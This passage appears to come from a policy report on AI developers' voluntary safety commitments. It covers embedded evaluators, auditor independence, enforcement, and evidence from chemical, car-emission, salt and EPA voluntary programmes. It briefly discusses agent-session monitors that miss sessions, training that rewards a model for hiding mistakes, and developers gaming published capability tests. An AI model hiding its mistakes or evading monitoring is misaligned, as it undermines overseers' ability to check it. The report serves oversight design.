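Developers have good reasons to control evaluators' access, since evaluators could take valuable methods to a rival, or an intruder could reach the company's systems through an evaluator's account. According to The Indian Express, the companies discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so no such bar covers whole organisations, though one could still apply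 to individuals.

A trade secret can also be evidence of a risk. For example, a training method that rewards a model for hiding mistakes may be both commercially valuable and the main reason for concern. A company that can redact anything confidential could remove the explanation of the risk and leave only a vague warning.

Evaluators' experience after the Hugging Face attack supports their complaints about time. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have reported on incomplete evidence.

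They praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them and said that, apart from the redacted confidential material, its edits removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. An evaluator can feel this pressure without being paid. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies provide the access and computing credits it needs.

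METR has still been willing to criticise a company it depends on for access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI systems automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This shows that a critical review need not end the relationship, though one case can't show that developers never punish criticism.

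Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, raises a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group. The evaluators' letter argued against embedding anyone who has other significant business with the developer. Gujarat's auditors had much smaller contracts at stake, yet most skewed their reports under the old system.

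The size of the teams also limits what they can find. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". To see what a small team can and can't do, suppose a company's monitor misses 2% of its agent sessions. If an auditor checks *n* sessions at random, the chance of finding no missed session is 0.98 to the power of *n*.

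| Sessions checked | Chance of finding no missed session |
|---|---|
| 50 | 36% |
| 150 | 5% |
| 300 | 0.2% |

A few people could check 300 sessions for one control, so a small team can usefully audit a narrow promise. It can't do the same for hundreds of controls while also testing new models. The calculation also assumes that the auditor samples from a complete list of sessions. If the company leaves the riskiest sessions off the list, checking more of the others won't help.

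Security concerns justify requiring evaluators to use company laptops and secure rooms, logging what they open and limiting what they copy, but not letting a company decide what they conclude. When the two sides disagree about a redaction, someone both trust could read the full text and decide within, say, ten working days. The evaluator could then publish on time, and the company would not have the final say on what is redacted.

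### California's auditor registry

A company that wants a favourable report can still hire a lenient auditor. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the quality of AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, and SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, according to CIO Dive.

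The June version of AB 1405 would have barred a registered auditor from silencing or punishing employees who report wrongdoing. A state agency could have investigated an auditor, removed it from the registry and referred the case to the attorney general, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. An earlier version also banned conflicts of interest, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*.

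The registry gives auditors something to lose by writing a false report. In Gujarat, repeated measurements served a similar purpose. But a registry does not itself change who chooses or pays the auditors, and an agency can punish a false report only if someone discovers it is false. The White House accord has the same gap. CNA reported that its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor.

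The signatories could close much of the gap themselves. If each of the six paid $5 million a year into a fund, an independent body would have $30 million a year to spend on audits. For each company, it could randomly choose an auditor with the right skills and no recent business with that company. It could pay the auditor a fixed fee and have a second auditor repeat one in five checks. A company with a specific security concern could reject one auditor if it gave its reasons in writing.

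The main obstacle is a shortage of qualified people. METR already works at two of the six companies, and a list of two or three organisations is too short for a random draw to make much difference. The fund could start with audits of ordinary controls that many security firms know how to check, such as access to model weights. It could leave the harder evaluations to METR, Apollo and government testers until more organisations can do them.

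## Responding to breaches and turning commitments into law

An auditor can report that a company has broken a commitment, but somebody else has to decide how to respond. The options range from a private letter to a new law.

### Five responses to a breach

| Response | Who can use it | What the company stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice | The office that monitors the commitment, an auditor or a trade association | Staff time spent explaining and correcting the failure |
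| Publication | Governments, journalists, campaigners, and auditors whose contracts let them publish | Its reputation with customers, staff and investors |
| Loss of membership or contracts | Whoever runs the scheme, for membership; government departments and other customers, for contracts | The scheme's name and benefits, or revenue |
| Action for deceptive statements | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and, if the statements misled them, investors | Legal costs, damages or penalties, and sometimes years of supervision |
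| Binding law | A legislature, and then the regulator it appoints | Fines, and the freedom to drop the promise |

A private notice is enough for many honest mistakes, such as a test report that arrives two days late. The notice needs a deadline for fixing the problem, because a company that can discuss a problem indefinitely has little reason to fix it.

Expelling a developer for breaking its commitments is awkward in AI, because a government wants the largest developers in its scheme and may lose the information an expelled company was sending. Contracts give the government more leverage. A department that buys a developer's model can write a voluntary commitment into the contract, for example by making payment conditional on an outside test report. Ordinary contract law then makes the commitment binding, at least for the models the department buys.

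A commitment can also set out in advance when the response to a breach becomes more severe. Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March 2027 without the outside tests it promised. The monitoring office writes to it privately on 3 March and allows ten working days for a reply. If the company has neither supplied the tests nor given a good reason by 17 March, the office makes the breach public the next day. After a second breach within a year, government departments sign no new contracts for the company's models until it complies. A timetable like this makes it harder for a company to argue its way out of a penalty and for officials to single out a company they dislike.

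### Responsible Care, a programme without sanctions

The American chemical industry tried to do without the stronger responses. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later its main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

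The programme's six codes set out more than 100 management practices but did not specify what results companies had to achieve. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but it set its own target and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, though one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It had expelled nobody when King and Lenox (2000) examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

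#### Members and non-members

King and Lenox used the reports that American plants have to file on their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They made two adjustments so that the comparison would be fair:

- They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
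- They compared each plant's emissions with the amount they would expect from a plant of its size and type.

Companies whose plants were dirtier than expected were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some calculations they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

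Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly 50% over the period, so a member could have truthfully reported a large improvement. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme probably didn't explain it. The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions, relative to output, by 39% since 2017. Nobody can credit Responsible Care with that cut without knowing what similar companies outside the programme achieved.

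Comparing members with non-members could also miss part of the programme's effect. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn campaigners' attention to those firms.

#### Pollution and accidents

Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that also affected pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with factors that influenced whether a company joined but should not otherwise have affected a plant's emissions. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. This effect is large given that plants in their sample were cutting pollution by 4% a year on average.

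The same two researchers found a more favourable result on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants. Matching members with similar non-members gave a lower estimate of 0.66. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

Companies may have taken the safety codes more seriously because an accident stops production and can kill their own workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If so, AI developers may follow a voluntary code on protecting their valuable model weights more readily than one on risks to the public.

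#### What outside certification added

From 2005 the association required members to have outsiders certify that they were following the programme. Two studies compared members with other chemical companies before and after this change, using data from 1996 to 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but neither provides evidence that certification made the programme effective.

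One likely reason is that the codes set no emission levels. A certifier can confirm that a company has a waste reduction programme without finding out whether the company pollutes less. An AI auditor would have the same problem with the vaguer White House promises of 2023, so it may be better to make them more specific before paying anyone to audit them.

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King argues that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. Responsible Care added impartial checks, but later results suggest they were not enough.

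King and Lenox contrast the programme with peer review in the nuclear industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had fewer members, they competed less, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. A trade association has much less power, partly because competition law often limits how far companies can punish one another. Like the nuclear operators, AI developers are few, but they compete at least as fiercely as chemical companies, so the penalties would probably have to come from outside the industry.

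### Who keeps a promise to police themselves

Some companies keep such promises without being forced. The EPA's Audit Policy reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them and correct them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined what happened at industrial plants after they joined the scheme.

On average, participating plants had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less often. But both changes were concentrated in plants that already had clean records, and Toffel and Short found no evidence of either in plants with a history of violations.

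Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that plants were more likely to follow through on a promise to police themselves if regulators closely monitored both them and their competitors. Plants that had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment were also more likely to follow through. Plants with poor records were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement.

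Close surveillance helped while explicit threats did not, plausibly because a company under threat makes a promise to end its immediate trouble and loses interest once the trouble has passed. Regular inspection, by contrast, gives every company a lasting reason to keep its promise and some assurance that its competitors are doing the same. For AI, this suggests that officials should routinely check all signatories and be wary of accepting a new promise from a developer in place of a penalty.

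The findings may not transfer fully to AI, because many AI safety promises aren't backed by a similar law. The plants in these studies were already subject to the Clean Air Act, so a regulator could punish them for excess pollution regardless of what they had promised.

Toffel and Short also explain why a regulator can learn more from a company that reports its own violation than from one that signs a code of conduct, which is easy to do. A company that reports itself takes a risk, because it reveals a fault that the regulator might never have found. An AI developer that promptly reports its own incidents therefore gives better evidence of its intentions than one that signs another pledge.

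### Two European promises that became law

#### Carbon dioxide from cars

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, down from about 186 grams in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises for 2009.

The European carmakers met an interim target for 2003, but progress then slowed. In 2008 the average new car sold in the EU still emitted about 154 grams. The industry had promised a cut of 46 grams and achieved about 32, or roughly 70%. Some of that cut would probably have happened anyway, because buyers were switching to diesel cars, which use less fuel.

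The promise had a serious design flaw, because the target applied to the industry's average and no carmaker had its own target. A company that sold heavier, more powerful cars could hope its competitors would make up the difference.

In April 2009 the EU replaced the promise with a regulation that set an average of 130 grams, phased in from 2012 and fully binding from 2015. Each manufacturer had its own target based on the weight of its cars, and one that missed its target paid a fine for every car it sold. In 2015 the rates were €5 for the first gram over the target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each one after that. A company that sold a million cars and missed by four grams would have owed €140 million.

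The official average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early, and reached about 120 in 2015. Part of this improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars' emissions on the road exceeded their official test results by about 9% in 2001 and about 40% in 2015. At the 2015 gap, a car with an official figure of 120 grams would have emitted nearly 170 on the road.

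The law improved test results more than the promise did, but it also gave carmakers a stronger reason to exploit the tests. AI developers would have a similar reason if a law fined them based on their results on one published test of dangerous capabilities. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret and checking how models behave after release.

The carmakers' promise also delayed binding rules. The regulation came more than a decade after the promise, and the first binding targets came three years after that. A government could shorten the wait by deciding in advance what will happen if a target is missed, as Belgium did with batteries, and by setting interim targets for each company.

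#### Disinformation

The EU took a more gradual route with disinformation. In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed a voluntary code of practice, promising steps such as closing fake accounts and labelling political advertising. When the Commission reviewed the code in 2020, it found that the companies lacked common definitions and indicators, which made their reports hard to compare.

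A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Companies could still choose which commitments to accept and could still leave, as Twitter did in May 2023.

In February 2025 the Commission and national regulators agreed to make the code part of the Digital Services Act from 1 July 2025. The code remains voluntary. But the largest platforms already had a legal duty to assess and reduce certain risks to society, and regulators can now use the code as a benchmark for judging how a platform handles disinformation. Independent auditors must also check each year whether the largest platforms are keeping the commitments they signed. A platform that breaches the act itself can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, whether or not it signed the code.

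This arrangement kept much of the detail that companies and officials had worked out over seven years, and it prevented platforms from escaping their legal duties by leaving the code. It is too early to say whether it has reduced disinformation, but it prompted at least one company to promise less. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube, and that it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments before the code became part of the act.

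### How AI promises acquired legal force

#### Laws that refer to a company's own promises

Since the Seoul summit, AI safety frameworks have similarly gone from a voluntary commitment to a legal requirement for some developers, who must now publish a framework and follow it.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
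| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same | For the duties on severe risks, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Size of company | Annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties | The same | No minimum |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

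Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer does not follow its own framework. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, so a company that breaks its framework and then claims to have followed it commits a further violation.

Stelling and colleagues point out that the law is still unclear about what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. Vague wording would make a breach especially hard to prove. The company can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A developer might weaken a rule on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and disclose the change on 31 March. A voluntary commitment could close this gap by requiring signatories to give 30 days' notice before any weaker rule takes effect.

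Under California's SB 53, large developers must explain how they use outside assessors but don't have to hire one. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. Until then, California officials may depend heavily on incident reports and employees to learn that a company has broken its framework.

The European Commission can consider a company's commitments under the code of practice when it sets a fine under the AI Act. Fines can also be much larger in the EU than in the United States. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

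#### Deceptive statements

A promise that no AI law covers can still have legal consequences if it misleads people. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their decisions.

The FTC has long used this power to enforce companies' voluntary privacy promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled and accepted an order governing its later conduct. The FTC later concluded that Facebook had broken the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. This method is powerful but slow, because the FTC can usually get only an order for a first deceptive statement, and a large fine becomes possible if the company breaks that order.

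AI safety promises are harder to enforce in this way. Facebook's users relied directly on what it said about their data, but an AI company could argue that few customers chose its chatbot because of a promise to the White House about testing for weapons risks. A breach also doesn't prove that the company was lying when it made the promise.

A company's claim that it tested every model last year is easier to disprove than a promise to test every model, which may have been a sincere plan that failed. The drafters of a commitment can therefore require each chief executive to publish a signed statement every year on which promises the company kept. A company that missed a promise would then have to admit it or risk making a false statement.

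#### The FTC's investigation

The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the agency is examining possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers.

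On 14 October the FTC sent both companies demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the agency did not say whether OpenAI's executives were among them. As of 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony.

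The FTC wants OpenAI's and Anthropic's marketing materials and their records of incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It could use these to compare what the companies told the public with what they did. The agency has not said it is examining their voluntary commitments, so the investigation may not settle whether a broken safety pledge counts as deception.

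The FTC also had only two of its five commissioners when the Senate held a hearing on a new nominee on 1 December, according to National Law Review's *Senate Commerce Committee Questions Federal Trade Commission Nominee* (2026). State attorneys general can bring their own cases whatever the FTC decides. Eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on 14 October, claiming that ChatGPT harms children.

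A new federal law is still some way off. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects any legislation to be hard to pass, partly because of President Trump's opposition. But Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027, which will give them the power to demand documents and testimony, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Committees could use that power to question executives in public about broken promises.

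### Whether legal exposure makes companies promise less

Companies have a reason to promise less if they can be punished for breaking their promises. In the United States, deception law strengthens this incentive because it applies most easily to companies that say the most. Investigators can check a developer against each precise safety promise it publishes, so a competitor that publishes none avoids this scrutiny.

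Google withdrew from the fact-checking commitments just before the EU code gained legal weight, which is good evidence that turning voluntary commitments into law can lead companies to abandon them. Other causes may have contributed. President Trump was about to take office, and Meta had just announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, where the EU code did not apply.

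The evidence from AI is weaker. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which fits the argument, but the company gave other reasons. Companies also wrote vague frameworks well before any law enforced them. California's fines are probably too small to explain much on their own. If outside tests of one model cost $2 million, a company that worried only about a $1 million fine would save money by skipping the tests. Its lawyers are more likely to worry about investigations, lawsuits and bad publicity.

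A weaker promise can also do more good if the company keeps it. Suppose a developer promises outside tests of all ten releases, faces no penalty for falling short, and has only five tested. If the risk of a fine leads it to promise seven tests and carry out all seven, the public gets two more tests. But replacing a precise promise with one that nobody can check is a serious loss, because outsiders can't tell whether the company tested seven models or none.

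Legislators can limit the incentive to stay silent by writing the most important terms into law and applying them to every large developer. A company then gains nothing by staying silent on those terms, and it can still promise more. SB 53 does this only in part, since it lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets each company set its own danger thresholds.

Legal exposure may also make companies less frank with their auditors. According to Infobae, the FTC's investigation includes the evaluator METR. A developer that expects investigators to read everything its evaluators write may give those evaluators less access. Investigators need some of this evidence, so keeping all of it secret would be a poor solution.

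A better approach would be to reduce the penalty for a company that reports its own breach within, say, 15 days and publishes a plan to correct it. The EPA's Audit Policy already works roughly this way. Given what Toffel and Short found about plants with poor records, a regulator should offer the reduction for a first breach and withdraw it if the company breaks the same commitment again.

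## Estimating whether a commitment changed behaviour

Before a government renews a voluntary commitment or replaces it with a law, it needs to know how much the commitment changed what companies did. A met target is weak evidence of that. Companies that were already improving are more likely to join, because joining requires little extra of them. And if officials measure progress from a year before the commitment began, they credit the commitment with improvements that companies had already made.

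Suppose a developer paid for two outside tests in 2024, four in 2025 and six in 2026. In January 2027 it promises to quadruple its testing from the 2024 level, and that year it pays for eight. It has kept its promise and can report six more tests a year than in 2024, but it added four of those before it signed. It might have added the other two anyway, since it was already adding two a year.

### The 33/50 programme

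Both errors affected the reported success of 33/50, the EPA's first voluntary programme, which began in February 1991. The EPA wanted to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Companies set their own goals and faced no penalty for staying out or leaving. Those that joined received certificates and good publicity.

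The EPA (1999) counted 1,294 participating companies in its final record of the programme. They were 13% of eligible companies but accounted for 62% of the releases in 1988. Total releases, including waste sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal, fell from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994, so the country reached the 50% target a year early.

But releases had already fallen to 1,265 million pounds by 1990, before the programme existed. From that level, a 21% cut was enough to meet the 33% target, and a 41% cut was enough to meet the 50% target. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994) found that about 40% of the reductions claimed up to 1992 came before the programme began, and that 26% came from companies outside it. The EPA chose the 1988 baseline because those figures were the best available when it designed the programme, and because it wanted to recognise what companies had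 already done.

The EPA's final figures allow a fuller breakdown of the fall of 824 million pounds between 1988 and 1995.

| Source of the fall | 1988–1990, before the programme | 1990–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that joined | 191 million pounds (23%) | 406 million pounds (49%) |
| Companies that did not join | 40 million pounds (5%) | 187 million pounds (23%) |

At most, then, about half of the fall could be a direct result of joining. The true share is smaller, because the companies that joined were already cutting their releases faster than the others, by 20.5% between 1988 and 1990 compared with 7.1%.

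Some of the reductions reported in the EPA's wider inventory of toxic releases never happened. Companies estimated their own releases and could change their method from year to year, and neither the EPA nor the states had to verify the results. One plant in Virginia reported that its methanol releases had fallen from 6.1 million pounds to 2.4 million in a year. State officials told GAO that only the plant's estimating method had changed, not the amount it released. An AI developer could similarly report more outside tests by splitting one large test into three.

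### A worked estimate

A difference-in-differences estimate uses companies outside a programme to work out what would probably have happened without it. In this invented example, some developers sign a commitment at the end of year 2. The table gives the average number of outside tests per developer.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Other developers | 2 | 3 | 6 |

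The calculation has three steps:

1. Find how much the signatories changed after signing: 10 − 6 = 4 tests.
2. Find how much the other developers changed over the same period: 6 − 3 = 3 tests.
3. Subtract the second change from the first: 4 − 3 = 1 test.

By this estimate, the commitment led each signatory to run one extra test. Simpler comparisons would give a much larger estimate, because the signatories ran four more tests in year 3 than in year 2, and four more than the other developers did in year 3.

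The method assumes that without the commitment, the signatories would have added three tests, as the other developers did. Nobody can observe this, but the earlier years provide a check. Between years 1 and 2, the signatories added two tests and the others added one. If that difference would have continued without the commitment, the signatories would have added four tests in year 3 anyway, and the commitment had no effect.

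The assumption can also fail in the other direction. Suppose the commitment led customers to expect outside tests from every developer, and this explains one of the three tests that the non-signatories added. Without the commitment they would have added only two, so the effect on each signatory would be two tests, twice the original estimate.

### Why estimates of 33/50 disagree

The same method can be applied to the EPA's totals by converting them into average yearly rates.

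| Average yearly fall in releases | 1988–1990 | 1990–1995 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that joined | 10.8% | 14.6% | 3.8 points faster |
| Companies that did not join | 3.6% | 8.5% | 4.9 points faster |

Both groups sped up, but the participants sped up slightly less, so these totals give no sign that joining helped. This rough calculation does not adjust for differences in industry or size. It would also miss any effect on companies outside the programme, some of which the EPA believed it had influenced.

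Economists who made more careful adjustments reached conflicting answers. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the American chemical industry from 1991 to 1993. After adjusting for differences between the companies that joined and those that did not, they found that participation led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises*, looked at 19 industry groups from 1991 to 1995 and concluded that an independent trend explained the fall. (The Khannas in the two pairs are different economists, Madhu and Neha.)

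The studies covered different industries and years, and they also disagree about the trend. According to *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008), Vidovic and Khanna argue that the programme's effect disappears once the calculation includes "time effects", which account for anything that changed releases at all companies in a particular year, such as a new law or a recession. If a study leaves these out, its estimate of the programme's effect may include those changes.

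Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, later studied individual plants rather than companies. Their sample was 2,034 plants whose parent companies had joined, of which 126 had also made commitments of their own. Between 1991 and 1995, those 126 plants cut their releases by 46.3%, and the others by 42.8%. After adjustments, two of the three main calculations showed no statistically significant effect. The third, which accounted for government inspections, showed a reduction, although the paper's conclusion reports no effect.

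That comparison can't show whether 33/50 worked, because both groups of plants belonged to companies that had joined. If a company's promise led all its plants to cut pollution, the comparison would miss the effect. Vidovic and Khanna therefore repeated the analysis on 8,583 plants, including some whose owners had not joined, and again found no significant effect.

A comparison of participants with non-participants can depend on which companies are included. Among 368 publicly traded companies, participants in the EPA's 33/50 program cut their releases by 42.4% and non-participants by 43.6%. Among the roughly 7,400 companies in the EPA's data, the figures were 41.8% and 30.4%. In *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program on toxic releases*, Bi and Khanna (2012) found that participants reduced their releases significantly faster, but the effect was weaker when they measured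 participation by company rather than by plant.

The programme may have had a modest effect that only some of these methods detect. Any effect was probably far smaller than the 50% cut that the EPA announced.

### Salt in English food

When a policy covers a whole country, there may be no outside group to compare it with. Researchers can instead check whether a trend shifted when the policy changed, which is called an interrupted time series design.

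In 2003 the UK's Food Standards Agency set out to cut average salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 grams by 2010. It later published voluntary targets for 85 types of food and tracked progress through national surveys that measured salt in people's urine over 24 hours, according to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"*. In 2011 England's Responsibility Deal replaced the scheme and gave food companies more freedom to set and monitor their own targets.

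*Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake* (Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues, 2019) used urine samples to compare trends in salt intake before and after the Deal began.

| Yearly fall in average daily intake | 2003–2010 | After the 2011 change |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.20 grams | 0.11 grams |
| Women | 0.12 grams | 0.07 grams |

The slowdown was statistically significant for both sexes. To estimate its effect, the researchers extended the old trend past 2011 and compared it with what people actually ate. In a simplified version of this calculation, seven more years at the old rate would have reduced men's intake by 1.40 grams a day, while seven years at the new rate would reduce it by 0.77 grams. The average man would then be eating 0.63 grams a day more than under the old trend, and the average woman 0.35 grams more.

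Laverty and colleagues then used a computer model to estimate how much disease the extra salt had caused. For 2011 to 2018, they estimated about 9,900 additional cases of heart and circulatory disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer, at a cost of £160 million. These figures are very uncertain. The middle half of the model's results for heart and circulatory disease ranged from 6,700 to 13,000 cases.

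Salt intake kept falling under the Responsibility Deal, but the study suggests that the decline slowed by more than 40%. Someone who checked only whether intake had fallen could have called the deal a success.

The result depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. That may be too optimistic, because companies may have made the easiest cuts first. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that salt reduction had stalled partly because many people dislike unsalted food and salt helps preserve food. The same expert doubted the link between salt and stomach cancer. An error there would affect the estimates of disease but not the change in trend.

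Urine samples are better evidence than companies' own reports, because they measure how much salt people consumed. But they can't separate the effect of what companies did from the effect of what people chose to eat. The Food Standards Agency had also campaigned to persuade the public to eat less salt, and if that campaign lost influence after 2011, intake would have fallen more slowly whatever the companies did.

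Since the earlier targets were also voluntary, the study compares two voluntary schemes, one more closely supervised than the other. It is useful evidence that independent monitoring matters, but it can't show how either scheme compares with a law or with no scheme.

### How large the effects usually are

*Reality Check* (2007), edited by Morgenstern and Pizer, compares seven environmental programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. In their summary for *Resources*, *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, they put the effects at between zero and 28%. For the six programmes on energy and climate, the range was zero to 10%, and most effects were closer to 5%.

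33/50, the only programme outside energy, had by far the largest effect in the comparison, but that estimate is also the most disputed. Morgenstern and Pizer acknowledged that one study had found higher emissions among participants after excluding two chemicals that an international treaty was phasing out.

The German cement industry is another example of why meeting a target may not show that a commitment changed behaviour. German industry as a whole had fulfilled most of its climate promises by 2000, five years early, but the cement companies' fuel efficiency had improved at about the same yearly rate as over the previous two decades. In the United States, the Climate Wise programme had little or no effect on participants' fuel use. It seemed to raise their demand for electricity slightly, but after two years the researchers could detect no effect.

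Denmark gave companies a tax rebate if they signed an energy agreement, and companies that broke the agreement had to repay it. Studies estimated energy savings of 2% to 8%, although the higher figure came from a small number of companies. Across the energy programmes, stronger incentives had only a small effect on how much each participant saved and a larger effect on how many companies joined. Participation affects the total saving because if participants save 5% but account for only a fifth of an industry's energy use, the industry saves 1% overall.

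Morgenstern and Pizer concluded that voluntary programmes were hard to recommend where a government wanted major changes in behaviour. Their percentages don't transfer to AI, because a safety test has no equivalent of a 5% cut in fuel use. Their comparison is still a reason to doubt claims that a voluntary commitment transformed an industry.

### Why AI commitments are harder to evaluate

Researchers who studied 33/50 had a numerical target, yearly data that companies were legally required to report, and thousands of companies that had not joined, but they still disagreed about whether the programme changed behaviour. Someone evaluating an AI commitment has much less to work with.

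Only a few companies build the most capable models. Suppose six of them sign a commitment, and the seventh, which does not sign, then improves the least. If signing made no difference and each company was equally likely to come last, this would still happen one time in seven.

Companies outside one commitment have often signed another. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, did not join the 2026 accord but had signed the White House and Seoul commitments, so their behaviour can't show how a developer acts when it has made no commitment.

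Nobody systematically recorded what companies were doing before they signed in 2023. The first companies to sign later scored higher than those that joined after them, but without scores from before they signed, researchers can't tell whether signing contributed to the difference.

AI also changes quickly, and several possible causes of a change in behaviour often occur close together. The Hugging Face attack happened in July 2026 and the companies signed the accord in September. If the companies monitor their agents more closely in 2027, either event could be the reason. Researchers had a similar problem with 33/50, which began soon after the EPA first published data on companies' toxic releases. Vidovic and Khanna point out that some companies may have cut pollution because of that publicity.

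The harms that matter most are too rare for a count of them to show whether a commitment worked. Suppose the industry has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a commitment halves that risk. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from 60% to 78%, so even ten years without one would be very weak evidence that the commitment had reduced the risk.

Smaller incidents are more common, but a commitment that requires companies to report incidents may raise the recorded number even as the true number falls.

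### Evidence that researchers could collect

#### Dated internal records

A company's own plans can show what it intended to do before it signed. Suppose a company's release plan in March includes no outside test of its next model. The company signs a commitment in April, and its revised plan later that month adds a test and gives the commitment as the reason. That would be fairly good evidence that the commitment had an effect. If the March plan already included the test, the commitment did not prompt it.

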